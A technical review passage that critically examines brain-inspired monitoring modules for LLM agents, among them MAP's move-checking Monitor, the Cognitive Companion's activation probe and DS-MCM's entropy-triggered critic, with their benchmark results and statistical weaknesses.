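In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Mondal and colleagues rewrote the puzzle so that GPT-4 could not rely on descriptions of it in its training data. Three lists, A, B and C, replace the pegs, and numbers replace the disks. Under Rule 1, only the rightmost number in a list can move. Under Rule 2, it can move only to the right end of a list whose numbers are all smaller. The goal is to reach C = [0, 1, 2].

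The Monitor's prompt includes a worked example in which the position is A = [], B = [1], C = [0, 2] and the Actor proposes moving 0 from C to B. To check Rule 1, the Monitor takes the length of C, which is 2, and subtracts the index of the number 0, which is 0 because counting starts from zero. The last number in a list always gives a difference of 1. Here the difference is 2, so the move breaks Rule 1. For Rule 2, the Monitor finds the largest number in B, which is 1. Since 0 is not larger than 1, the move also breaks Rule 2, and the Monitor rejects it, giving both reasons.

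The Actor might next propose two moves, 2 from C to A and 2 from C to B. Both are legal, so the search begins. Moving 2 to A gives A = [2], B = [1], C = [0], and then moving 1 from B to C leaves the puzzle one move from the goal. Moving 2 to B gives B = [1, 2] and C = [0], and even the best second move from there leaves the puzzle two moves from the goal. An accurate Evaluator therefore rates moving 2 to A higher, and that move enters the plan.

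The real Evaluator was less reliable. Mondal and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate a method for estimating the remaining distance. The method adds up how far each number's index is from its final index, with a penalty for any number in the wrong list. GPT-4's output also included the false statement that this sum never overestimates the number of moves. With A = [2], B = [] and C = [0, 1], the sum is at least 2, but one move finishes the puzzle.

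### Results with GPT-4

Mondal and colleagues compared MAP with GPT-4 alone, GPT-4 given a few worked solutions, and chain of thought, in which the worked solutions also explain the reasoning behind each step. They also compared it with two methods that call the model many times. In multi-agent debate, several copies of the model, all with the same role, discuss a problem. In tree of thoughts, the model proposes several partial solutions, scores them and continues from the best.

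Four of the tasks involved finding paths between rooms, and two came from *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning problems. In its Logistics problems, trucks and aeroplanes carry packages between locations. Its Blocksworld problems involve stacking blocks with one hand, and the "Mystery" version gives the objects and actions arbitrary names so that the words' usual meanings don't help. StrategyQA contains questions that need several steps of reasoning, such as whether Aristotle owned a laptop. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, not counting path and Hanoi solutions that include an illegal move.

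| Task | GPT-4 alone | Chain of thought | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path to the larger reward (13 problems) | 54 | 91 | 100 |
| Shortest path, four steps (20) | 20 | 47 | 95 |
| Path after a door closes (13) | 54 | 69 | 85 |
| Path after the rewards change (13) | 31 | 54 | 48 |
| Tower of Hanoi, three disks (24) | 11 | 42 | 74 |
| Tower of Hanoi, four disks | 2 | 5 | 24 |
| PlanBench Mystery Blocksworld | 0.2 | 10.6 | 27.4 |
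| PlanBench Logistics | 7 | 17 | 24 |
| StrategyQA (100) | – | 84.7 | 87.7 |

MAP scored highest on every task except the paths with changed rewards, but some of its leads are small and some rest on few problems. The gain on StrategyQA is three questions in a hundred, and the PlanBench scores come from a single run. On the three-disk puzzle, GPT-4 with worked solutions scored 46%, a little above chain of thought, while tree of thoughts averaged 6%.

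MAP's configuration also changed from task to task. Mondal and colleagues left out tree search on PlanBench because it was too expensive, and on Mystery Blocksworld they left out the TaskDecomposer too. One of the larger relative gains therefore came from a reduced version built around the loop of proposing and checking actions. This version depended heavily on the worked examples given to each module. Without examples, MAP solved 8.2% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems, compared with 0.2% for GPT-4 alone.

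*Nature Communications* published a version of the work in 2025 as *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*. In a talk of the same name, Momennejad gives figures that mostly match the 2023 preprint: a rise from 11% to 74% on the Tower of Hanoi, a rise from 50% for the best alternative to 95% on four-step paths, and no invalid moves even on unfamiliar problems. She says that up to 31% of the other methods' moves were invalid, but in the preprint 31% is the rate for MAP without its Monitor, and GPT-4 alone reached 30% with three disks and 50% with four. The preprint also says that MAP made no invalid moves on the path tasks, but its table lists 1% on the paths with a closed door.

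The conclusions changed more than the numbers between the preprint and the journal version. The preprint's abstract attributes the benefit to a modular, multi-agent approach, while the journal's attributes it to knowledge from cognitive neuroscience. The preprint's experiments better support the claim about modularity, because none of them compares MAP with a system that divides the work as finely but isn't modelled on the brain.

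### What the Monitor adds and what it costs

To find out which modules mattered, Mondal and colleagues removed them one at a time and ran MAP on the three-disk puzzle again.

| Version of MAP | Solved (%) | Invalid moves (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 74 | 0 |
| Without the TaskDecomposer | 50 | 0 |
| Without tree search | 32 | 0 |
| Without the Monitor | 27 | 31 |

They conclude that the Monitor was the most important part. It clearly kept moves legal, but it led tree search by about one solved puzzle in 24.

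The 31% also overstates how much GPT-4 needs a monitor in general. GPT-4 with worked solutions and no Monitor broke the rules in only 12% of its moves. MAP's design may have produced some of the extra errors, because the Actor has to propose two different moves each time. Most positions in the puzzle allow only three legal moves, and positions with all the numbers in one list allow only two. An Actor that reliably finds the best move can still propose an illegal one as its second.

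The Actor broke rules even though its prompt asks for valid moves and states the same two rules as the Monitor's prompt, in the same words. The prompts differ in their examples, which are two complete solutions for the Actor and two worked rule checks for the Monitor, one ending in "invalid" and one in "valid". MAP uses GPT-4 for both roles, so both modules have whatever blind spots GPT-4 has. Mondal and colleagues did not test an Actor that did the Monitor's rule checks within its own answer, so the ablation cannot establish whether the benefit came from using a separate module or from doing the checks.

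MAP's accuracy was expensive. The table gives averages for one three-disk puzzle.

| Method | Calls to the model | Input tokens | Output tokens | Solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with worked solutions | 1 | 811 | 190 | 46 |
| Tree of thoughts | 46 | 26,650 | 7,524 | 6 |
| MAP | 149 | 109,090 | 14,544 | 74 |
| MAP, reusing stored answers | 42 | 47,242 | 2,766 | 77 |

The Monitor accounted for 46 of MAP's 149 calls and nearly half of its output. The caching version of MAP reuses the modules' stored answers when the same prompt comes up again. Tree of thoughts made slightly more calls than that version but solved far fewer puzzles, so more calls are not enough by themselves. However, tree of thoughts is a weak control, because it did much worse than a single call with worked solutions. GPT-4 could have written about 14 complete solutions with the output tokens that the caching version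 used, and a fair test would include some method of choosing among them.

In this puzzle, a few lines of ordinary code could replace the Monitor, checking moves without error and with almost no computation. An LLM is more useful as a checker when the rules are hard to program, but its accuracy is then less certain. Even with the Hanoi rules, 2% of the moves were invalid in a version of MAP built from the smaller Llama3-70B model. That version still solved 50% of the puzzles, compared with 29% for the same model using chain of thought.

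A check for legality also misses mistakes that break no rule. Mondal and colleagues examined the logs of one run in which MAP failed on six of 24 puzzles. The Monitor had made no errors. In all six, MAP had chosen moves that brought it no closer to its subgoal, and in five it had returned to a position it had already visited. The prompts for the Hanoi modules contain the current position but no list of earlier ones, so no module could detect the repetition. This kind of monitor would also miss an agent repeating the same failed installation command, because each repeat is still a well-formed command.

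### Reasoning models without the modules

Reasoning models, introduced since late 2024, write out a long chain of working before they answer. They do much better on PlanBench than the older GPT-4, without any added modules. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 52.8% of Mystery Blocksworld problems and 94% of 200 Logistics problems.

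In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave newer models 50 problems of each kind and averaged the scores from three runs.

| System | Mystery Blocksworld (%) | Logistics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 10.6 | 17 |
| GPT-4 in MAP | 27.4 | 24 |
| o1-preview | 52.8 | 94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.3 | 49.3 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 97.0 | 96.8 |

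These studies use different problems and marking, so only large gaps between their results mean much. GPT-5.4 scored oddly low, averaging about 28% over four PlanBench tasks, while the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% in the same study. The prompt, the settings or the marking is a more likely cause than a lack of ability. La Malfa and colleagues used another LLM to compare each plan with a reference answer, and they acknowledge that this kind of marking is fragile.

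PlanBench problems might also have been in the newer models' training data. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) avoided this by using 360 newly generated problems in eight domains and checking every plan with a validation program. The new problems were also much harder, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld, where PlanBench has at most five. Without tools, GPT-5 solved 205 problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best conventional planning program tested.

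They then replaced every meaningful name with a random string, as a stricter form of the Mystery test. The number of problems solved fell to 152 for GPT-5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model, went from 20 to zero. Gemini identified some of the disguised domains in its reasoning, including Blocksworld. In the four domains it never identified, it solved only seven fewer problems than before, so memory of familiar puzzles cannot explain most of its success. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) similarly found that Gemini 3 Pro's Blocksworld plans were close to the shortest possible and that it still performed well when the task was disguised.

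Long reasoning appears to separate the models that succeed from those that fail. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 with chain of thought solved 92% of ordinary Blocksworld puzzles but only 18% of the Mystery version. QwQ-32B, a much smaller reasoning model, did well on both, and typically wrote 15,000 to 20,000 tokens for each Mystery puzzle it solved. MAP produced about 14,500 output tokens for each Hanoi puzzle. The tasks are different, but these amounts suggest that careful planning still takes reasoning models many tokens, which they generate in one call, while MAP spreads them over many calls.

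Researchers have also tested larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used up to eight disks because earlier work had reported almost complete collapse at that size, which requires at least 255 moves. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, notes that each added disk doubles the length of the solution and that small errors compound quickly. A checker may therefore still help on long problems, even though it no longer does with three disks.

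La Malfa and colleagues tested a different checker from MAP's on newer models. In their system, LLM modules translate the problem into a formal planning language, a validation program reports errors, other modules repair them, and a conventional planner finds the solution. On Mystery Blocksworld, this raised GPT-5.4's score from 33.3% to 100%, but Gemini-3-flash's only from 97.0% to 97.3%. The system did not clearly help either model on scheduling tasks, where GPT-5.4 already did well or the difficulty had another source. The benefit of outside checking thus depended on how often the model failed without it. The part of the system that guaranteed legal plans was conventional software with no link to the brain.

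### Weighing emotion and standards

Many decisions about how to treat other people lack the explicit rules that puzzles have. *PsychoAgent* (Amanlou, Abed Azad and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent designed for such situations. One LLM, the "conflict-aware executive controller", receives the current situation and the agent's personality, beliefs, relationships, emotional state and memories. The prompt describes the conflicting pressures, and the controller then generates the agent's words and actions.

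Amanlou and colleagues take the idea of conflict monitoring from research on the ACC and claim no closer resemblance to the brain. Unlike MAP's Monitor, their controller makes the decision itself, and no other module can reject its output. By this report's definition, it is therefore a decision-maker that takes conflict into account rather than a monitor.

The agent has one store of factual memories and one of emotional memories, and each memory has a salience score from 0 to 1. For every decision, the agent retrieves the ten factual memories closest in meaning to the situation. It also finds the 30 closest emotional memories and keeps the ten with the highest salience. The agent's emotional state is a set of numbers between 0 and 10. After each step, an LLM proposes changes to these numbers, and the system applies a tenth of each change.

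In one of three test scenarios, a teacher called Sara finds an overdue notice for the electricity bill. Her husband says it is not a big deal, and their daughter is close enough to hear. One of Sara's emotional memories, with a salience of 0.98, is of a winter in her childhood when the power was cut off while adults argued about money. The other scenarios involve criticism at work and a friend who shares a secret. Of 36 emotional memories, the researchers marked ten in each scenario as critical to the conflict.

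The full system retrieved 93% of the critical memories on average, compared with 50% for a version that ignored salience and 67% for a version that also put all memories in one store. Each version supplied the controller with 20 memories. The full system came first in all three scenarios, and the overall difference between versions was significant (p = 0.028), but three scenarios were too few for a comparison between any two versions to reach significance.

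This result was close to guaranteed. The researchers assigned both the labels and the salience scores in Sara's scenario, and they gave all ten critical memories a salience of 0.82 or more and none of the other 26 a salience above 0.78. The first stage removes only six of the 36 memories, so picking the ten most salient of the rest is bound to find nearly all the critical ones.

Amanlou and colleagues also tested whether the full system behaved better than the other two versions. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning switched off and generated three responses for each version in each scenario. Five people rated the 27 responses from 1 to 5 without knowing which version had produced them. The full system averaged 4.76, compared with 4.62 and 4.60 for the other two, but the differences were not significant after the researchers adjusted for how each person used the scale (p = 0.12).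 They suggest that the conflict was so obvious from the prompt that any version could respond sensibly.

All three versions also used the same controller. The experiment varied the information given to the controller but did not compare the controller with a simpler prompt that left out the competing pressures. A separate three-day simulation of Sara's family had no comparison version. In that simulation, Sara's stress rose from 3.0 to about 8.1. After a prompt asked her to reflect, the average salience of her negative memories fell from about 0.88 to 0.52, while her husband's barely changed.

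## Watching a run in progress and deciding when to step in

A monitor has to follow the whole run to catch an agent that keeps repeating a failed command. The engineer building the monitor has to choose what it reads, how often, and what it may do when it finds a problem.

A monitor can read the agent's text, its confidence or its activations. Text is available for any agent, but it may leave out information that the model has. Confidence usually means the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens (words or parts of words). Reading activations requires access to the model's internals and may work better on some models than others. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026), probes for six "metacognitive states", including effort, had an accuracy of 0.63 on a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, 0.85 on one with 14 billion, and 1.00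 on two larger ones. On Llama-4-Scout, from another model family, accuracy was 0.74.

Checking a run more often catches problems earlier but uses more compute, especially if each check is another LLM call. A monitor can add advice to the agent's prompt, make the agent think for longer, stop the run, or call in a human. Unneeded advice may do little harm, but stopping a run unnecessarily throws away work that might have succeeded.

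Ordinary software already does some of this monitoring. *The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026) mentions LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, which ends a run after 25 steps by default, and OpenHands, a coding agent that uses fixed rules to recognise five patterns of being stuck. A rule that compares commands would catch the installation loop. A more elaborate monitor is useful mainly when an agent keeps rewording the same idea, because a rule that compares text may miss the repetition.

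### A running summary

*Lyfe Agents* (Kaiya, Naim and colleagues, 2023) describes an early LLM system with a self-monitoring module. The system uses OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for characters in a 3D virtual town, and each character's self-monitor keeps a short summary of recent events. To update it, an LLM receives the old summary, the latest events and the character's goal, and writes a new summary that emphasises whatever is new or relevant to the goal. The module that chooses actions reads this summary instead of the raw stream of events.

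The self-monitor runs asynchronously, updating the summary at its own pace while the character continues to act. It does so only when there is something new to add, which limits the cost. Kaiya and colleagues took the idea from a proposal that self-monitoring is a key part of human consciousness. A separate module, modelled on the PFC, chooses high-level actions such as starting a conversation.

Kaiya and colleagues tested the design with a murder mystery in which a police officer has to identify the killer by talking to other characters. After 15 minutes, the officer named the right suspect more than 60% of the time, even in the hardest version, which had nine characters. They then removed the self-monitor and passed the goal and the raw events straight to the other modules. They report much worse performance but show the results only in a chart.

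Removing the self-monitor also changed how the characters answered questions in the interviews that Kaiya and colleagues used to score them afterwards. A complete character began each interview by summarising the 15 memories most relevant to the question, but a character without the self-monitor did not. Some of the gap may therefore have arisen in the interview rather than during the investigation.

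The self-monitor does not judge whether the character is making progress. A separate check, which uses no LLM, ends conversations that become repetitive. The summary can also carry mistakes forward, because each version starts from the previous one. Marta, a hotel manager, begins with a memory of a fight between Richard and the victim. After 35 updates, her summary refers to "our fight" with Richard, apparently making her a participant.

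### The Cognitive Companion

Khan and Khan's Cognitive Companion judges an agent's progress by classifying it as on track, looping, drifting away from the task, or stuck. Khan and Khan compare it to a thinking partner who stays silent until there is a problem, and don't model it on a particular brain region. Most of their tests used Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google, both to run the agent and to monitor it.

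In the first version, the same LLM checks the agent after every second step. It receives the three most recent steps and returns a status, a one-sentence reason and, if necessary, guidance, all within 80 tokens. The design allows the system to add the guidance to the agent's context, alert a person, or reframe the task. Khan and Khan used only the first option in their experiments, so they have no results on alerting a person.

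The second version uses a probe, which needs no extra call to the model. As the agent writes, the system records the activations at layer 28 of the model's 42 layers and averages them over the last ten tokens. This gives a list of 2,560 numbers, φ. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, then calculates

P(degraded) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·φ + b))

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. "Degraded" covers looping, drifting and being stuck. The system intervenes if the probability passes 0.55 at one of the checks, which again come every two steps. The probe adds no measurable running time, but its single number cannot show which of the three problems the agent has.

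Khan and Khan report an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.840 for their best probe. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen degraded step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen step that is on track. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They calculated the figure by cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest.

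The data consisted of just 35 steps, ten of them degraded. The probe ranked its own training examples perfectly, which is easy with 2,560 numbers per example. Khan and Khan chose layer 28 because it scored best of four layers on these same examples, so its score of 0.840 is probably somewhat too high. The other three scored between 0.72 and 0.78. The labels were proxies from the LLM version of the Companion, so the score measures how well the probe agrees with another monitor, which may be wrong.

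The Companion's most striking result was a 52–62% reduction in repetition on the Liar Paradox, the puzzle of whether "this sentence is false" is true. A model can go back and forth on this puzzle indefinitely. Khan and Khan measured repetition as the share of the distinct words in two consecutive steps that appear in both. The LLM version achieved the reduction in two sessions, in one of them from 0.367 to 0.176. Monitoring took about 10% of the total running time in those sessions and about 11% in the later tests. In their abstract, Khan and Khan describe the reduction as applying to "loop-prone tasks", but it comes from this one task.

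A second experiment tested each version, and the agent alone, three times on each of six tasks. The table shows the effect on the quality of the agent's work as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A positive value means the work was better with the Companion.

| Task | Type | LLM version | Probe version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar Paradox | Loop-prone | +0.71 | +2.04 |
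| Ship of Theseus | Loop-prone | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Consciousness | Open-ended | +0.43 | +0.87 |
| Start-up design | Open-ended | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Database decision | Structured | −0.82 | 0.00 |
| Algorithm design | Structured | +0.77 | +0.73 |

The average effect was 0.047 for the LLM version and 0.471 for the probe. Most of the probe's advantage comes from the Liar Paradox task, without which its average would be about 0.16. The LLM version had a large effect on repetition in the first experiment, but that effect averaged almost exactly zero over the six tasks.

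Khan and Khan conclude that the Companion helps on loop-prone and open-ended tasks and is neutral or harmful on structured ones. For structured tasks, they report average effects of −0.29 for the LLM version and 0.00 for the probe, but their results for the individual tasks average about −0.03 and +0.37, respectively. They also report +0.37 for the LLM version on loop-prone tasks, where averaging the individual results the same way gives about −0.06. Their data therefore give little support to their advice to switch the Companion off for structured tasks.

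Three runs per condition are also too few to measure effects of this size. By the usual formula, the standard error of d is about 0.8 even if the Companion has no effect, so every value in the table except +2.04 could easily be due to chance. Gemma itself scored the quality of the work, which makes the judging partly self-referential. In some runs the Companion never intervened, yet the agent did at least as well as it did alone. Khan and Khan call this a "presence effect" and suggest biased judging, random variation or some form of priming. Priming seems unlikely, since the agent received no guidance in those runs.

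Only three of the 32 training examples that Khan and Khan collected for the six-task experiment were degraded, too few to calculate a cross-validated AUROC for the probe. The AUROC of 0.840 comes from an earlier session. The training tasks also overlapped with the test tasks, so the experiment does not show that the probe works on new tasks.

In a third experiment, the LLM version intervened about once per run for two smaller models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, but their quality scores did not change at all. Khan and Khan suggest that models of this size may be unable to act on advice. But they measured quality here mainly by the length and completeness of the responses, so the lack of any change may mean that the measure was too crude to detect an improvement. Repetition did fall slightly for Llama.

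### When an intervention does harm

Khan and Khan's formal objective for the Companion treats a missed problem as worse than a needless interruption. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) tested LLM critics that interrupt agents during a task and found that the outcome depended less on how well the critic predicted failure than on how the agent reacted to correction. This is a reason to be careful with Khan and Khan's ranking.

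The trade-off is between recovery and disruption. Let p be the agent's success rate without help, r the share of failing runs that an intervention rescues, and d the share of succeeding runs that it ruins. Intervening in every run changes the success rate by

(1 − p)r − pd

Suppose stepping in rescues 30% of the runs that would have failed (r = 0.3) and ruins 20% of those that would have succeeded (d = 0.2). An agent that succeeds 20% of the time on its own would then succeed 40% of the time, because it has far more failures to rescue than successes to ruin. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on its own would drop to 70%.

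A more accurate monitor does less damage because it interrupts fewer good runs, but even a perfect one can gain no more than (1 − p)r, which is 6 points for the stronger agent. Only better advice, or an agent that makes better use of it, can raise this limit. This fits the paper's finding that intervention brought modest but reliable gains where agents often failed.

*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* recommends estimating r and d in a small pilot before switching a monitor on. If d (disruption) is larger than r, it is better to let the agent finish and then select among the results. The paper also advises against intervening early in a run. In the Liar Paradox session for which Khan and Khan give full figures, the Companion's only intervention came at step 2.

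### A fast check that triggers a slow one

A monitor can limit both computation and disruption by running a lightweight check at every step and calling an LLM critic only when the result is abnormal. *Deep Search with Hierarchical Meta-Cognitive Monitoring Inspired by Cognitive Neuroscience* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a monitor of this kind, DS-MCM, for agents that answer difficult questions through many rounds of searching and reasoning. The design follows an account of human metacognition in which a fast process detects conflict or surprise and a slower one reflects on it.

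The fast check compares the agent's uncertainty with the uncertainty in the evidence. An agent should be unsure when its sources disagree and fairly sure when they agree. After each search, the system groups the top five documents by meaning and calculates the searching entropy,

SE = −Σ p_i ln p_i

where p_i is the share of the evidence in group i. If all five documents are in one group, SE is 0. If each is in a group of its own and counts equally, SE is 1.61. Reasoning entropy (RE) applies the same formula to the model's probabilities for each next token and averages the result over its reasoning.

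Sun and colleagues then fit a straight line to steps from successful runs to find the RE that normally goes with a given SE:

expected RE = a·SE + b

The system flags a step if its RE differs from the expected value by more than two standard deviations of the differences in successful runs. Suppose a is 0.5, b is 0.3 and this limit is 0.4. If the documents all agree, the expected RE is only 0.3, so the system flags a step with an RE of 0.9. If they all differ, the expected RE is about 1.1, so the system accepts an RE of 0.9 but flags one of 0.5 because the agent is too confident.

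A signal that measures only conflict stays low when an LLM is confidently wrong. Checking for excessive confidence addresses this weakness, but it needs evidence that is visibly divided. If an agent confidently repeats a failed command and gets the same clear error each time, its low uncertainty matches the consistent evidence, so such a check would probably flag nothing.

A flagged step goes to the slow monitor, an LLM critic with a memory of earlier runs. Sun and colleagues built the memory from 500 past runs, using GPT-5.2 to describe what the agent had done well or badly at each step. They labelled every step of a failed run as a failure, although some of those steps must have been sound. The critic receives the two successful steps and the two failed steps most similar to the flagged one. It then checks for an error and, if it finds one, writes a suggestion for the agent's next step.

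They tested three open models on four sets of search tasks and compared DS-MCM with an ordinary LLM critic that checked every step. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Model running the agent | No monitor | Critic at every step | DS-MCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | 57.0 | 58.6 | 63.2 |
| MiroThinker-DeepResearch | 44.5 | 45.2 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.2 | 34.8 | 41.1 |

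DS-MCM also added less time to runs than the critic that checked every step, 3–7% compared with 12–22% on the two task sets for which Sun and colleagues report times. The weakest agent gained the most, as expected from the trade-off between recovery and disruption. Sun and colleagues used samples of 100 questions for two of the four task sets, so one percentage point there is a single question.

The evidence for DS-MCM is much stronger than for the Companion, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the two-level design. When Sun and colleagues removed the memory, accuracy on one task set fell from 62% to 53% for Tongyi, from 26% to 23% for MiroThinker and from 29% to 23% for Qwen. Without its memory, DS-MCM was about as accurate as the ordinary critic, which scored 55%, 24% and 22% on the same questions. Removing only the searching entropy lowered accuracy by two to five percentage points.

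The memory holds lessons written by GPT-5.2, and the ordinary critic had no access to them. Some of the gain may therefore come from GPT-5.2's advice, which an engineer could also put directly into the agent's prompt. Neither the main comparison nor the ablation includes an agent with the lessons in its prompt. The lessons do seem fairly general, since Tongyi still reached 60% and MiroThinker 25% with a memory built from a different set of tasks.

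Sun and colleagues also tested how well the slow monitor could find the step at which a group of agents had gone wrong. The memory raised GPT-5's accuracy from 19% to 29% on a set of failures put together by hand, and from 14% to 51% on an automatically generated set. These are large gains, but GPT-5 still picked the wrong step at least about half the time, even with the complete record of a failed run.

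### Monitors that set the level of effort

A monitor can also control how much work the agent puts into a problem, as in the theory of the expected value of control. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2021) describes a similar calculation for artificial agents. A fast solver proposes an answer, and a metacognitive module estimates whether a slow solver would bring enough extra reward to justify the extra resources it would use. The module bases this estimate partly on a self-model that records how the solvers did on past tasks.

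More recent systems often leave the estimate to an LLM. In *Think²* (2026), the model that answers a question first classifies it as suited to a direct answer or to a longer cycle of planning and checking. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, finds that researchers often use the term "metacognition" whenever they prompt a model to reflect on its answer and revise it. Setting the level of effort is closer to the psychological meaning, because a judgement about the task changes how the system tackles it.

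Oh (2025), in *Before you ‹think›, monitor*, turned a theory published in 1979 by the psychologist John Flavell into a loop for LLMs and measured the result. The loop has three stages:

- **Monitor:** The model rates the difficulty of the problem, m, from 0 to 1 without solving it.
- **Generate:** It picks one of 20 strategies and writes a solution. The limit on its length is 400 + 400m tokens, and the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the output is, is 0.3 + 0.2m.
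- **Verify:** It scores the solution from 0 to 1 for coherence, plausibility, consistency and whether it answers the question.

If the four scores average at least 0.85, the loop ends. Otherwise the scores go back to the first stage, where low scores should lead the model to raise its difficulty rating. For example, a problem rated 0.5 gets 600 tokens and a temperature of 0.4. If the first attempt fails and the rating rises to 0.8, the next attempt gets 720 tokens and a temperature of 0.46. After three rounds, the system returns the solution with the best average score.

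Oh tested the loop with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 659 school-level arithmetic problems. Oh compared the loop with Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own answer, and Self-Verification, in which the model writes several answers and checks them by working backwards.

| Method | Correct (%) | Seconds per problem | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Verification | 67.07 | 7.52 | 1.2 |
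| Self-Refine | 68.44 | 6.98 | 2.0 |
| Flavell-based loop | 75.42 | 9.60 | 1.3 |

The loop solved 46 more problems than Self-Refine but took 37.5% longer. Oh suggests that judging the problem first leads to better initial solutions, since the loop needed only one round for about 70% of the problems. The experiment cannot confirm this because the other two methods lacked the loop's 20 strategies, which came from an earlier project in which GPT-4 had labelled problems from the same collection by the skills they required. A version with the strategies but no difficulty rating would show how much the monitor contributed. Oh also used only one model, ran each method once, and did not compare the methods with simply asking the model for one answer.

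The loop also depends on the model's description of its own state. Oh cites research in which confidence calculated from token probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers better than confidence the model expressed in words. Even sensible formulas will allocate effort badly if the difficulty rating is poor.

*Do LLMs Dream of Electric Emotions?* (Sethi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more elaborate measure for groups of LLMs, the metacognitive state vector. It has five parts, each a weighted average on a scale from 0 to 100.

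| Part | What it combines |
|---|---|
| Emotional response (ER) | Intensities of several emotions |
| Correctness evaluation (CE) | Logic, factual accuracy and fit to the context |
| Experiential matching (EM) | Similarity to stored knowledge and earlier responses |
| Conflicting information (CI) | Contradictions within a response, between sources and over time |
| Problem importance (PI) | Consequences, urgency and scope |

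The vector determines whether the group answers quickly in parallel ("System 1") or works through the problem in sequence ("System 2"). High conflict or importance favours System 2. Low confidence that the answer is correct should favour it too, but in the 2025 paper low uncertainty triggers deliberation, which is probably a mistake. The vector also influences which role each model takes, such as expert or critic, and how strongly each model affects the others.

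Sethi and colleagues illustrate the rules with invented scores for three models but report no experiment. In their example, the strength of a model's influence is

influence = 1 / (1 + e^−x/10), where x = 0.1ER + 0.2CE + 0.1EM + 0.3PI + 0.3CI

One model, a confident expert, scores 90 for correctness and 20 for conflict, while another, an unsure critic, scores 30 for correctness and 80 for conflict. From all their scores, the formula gives x = 54.5 for the expert and x = 54 for the critic, so both have an influence of about 0.996. The rule fails to distinguish them because, with these weights, high conflict makes up for low confidence.

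The rule for changing roles is very sensitive to the choice of scale. It gives each role a score T, which is another weighted sum of the five parts, and then calculates

P(role) = e^T(role) / Σ e^T(other roles and this one)

When there are only two roles and their scores differ by five points on the 100-point scale, the higher-scoring role has a 0.993 probability of being chosen. If an engineer rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, which Sethi and colleagues allow, that probability drops to 0.51, so the choice is almost random.

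Members of the same team later built a working demonstration, described in *Implementation of a Metacognition Framework for Self-Awareness and Self-Regulation* (Courchaine, Sethi and Qiu, 2026). Copies of Llama 3.2 rate themselves on the five parts, and the program averages the ratings and compares the results with thresholds. On the slow route, an expert, a critic, an evaluator and a synthesiser work in turn. The process can stop early, for instance if successive confidence scores exceed 85% or conflict drops below 20%.

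Courchaine and colleagues show three examples, in which the program answered "What is the capital of California?" by the fast route and sent a question about a mathematical algorithm and another about whether people use only 10% of their brains to the slow one. They did not measure whether the slow route gave better answers.

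## Reflection and simulation when the agent has no task

After an agent finishes or abandons a task, a module modelled on the DMN can use the idle time to review the record of what the agent did or to imagine what might happen next. Only the review is monitoring, because imagining what might happen does not involve judging how the agent has done.

### The default mode network as a reinforcement learner

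In reinforcement learning, an agent finds out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Dohmatob, Dumas and Bzdok (2020), in *Dark control*, propose that the DMN does something similar, improving behaviour with remembered and imagined experience when the outside world demands little attention. They use the field's standard terms:

- The state, s, is the situation the agent is in. Their examples are "happy", "sad" and "puzzled", so a state can include the agent's own condition.
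- The action, a, is what the agent does, such as read, run or laugh.
- The reward, r, is a number for the satisfaction that follows, or for aversion if it is negative.
- The policy gives the probability of each action in each state.
- An experience is one complete step, (s, a, r, s′), where s′ is the next state.
- Replay means drawing stored experiences from memory and learning from them again.

The agent learns an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. Each replayed experience gives a target for that estimate:

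target = r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The prediction error is the gap between the estimate and the target, and the agent adjusts its estimates to reduce this error.

Suppose the agent with the failed installation command has three stored experiences. All its estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and for simplicity each replay sets the estimate to its target.

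| Replay | State | Action | Reward | Next state | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Folder exists | Install | 10 | Finished | 10 |
| Second | Folder missing | Create folder | 0 | Folder exists | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Third | Folder missing | Install | −1 | Folder missing | −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1 |

When the folder is missing, the agent now assigns a higher value to creating it than to trying to install, even though creating a folder has never directly earned a reward. The agent improved its policy without running another command.

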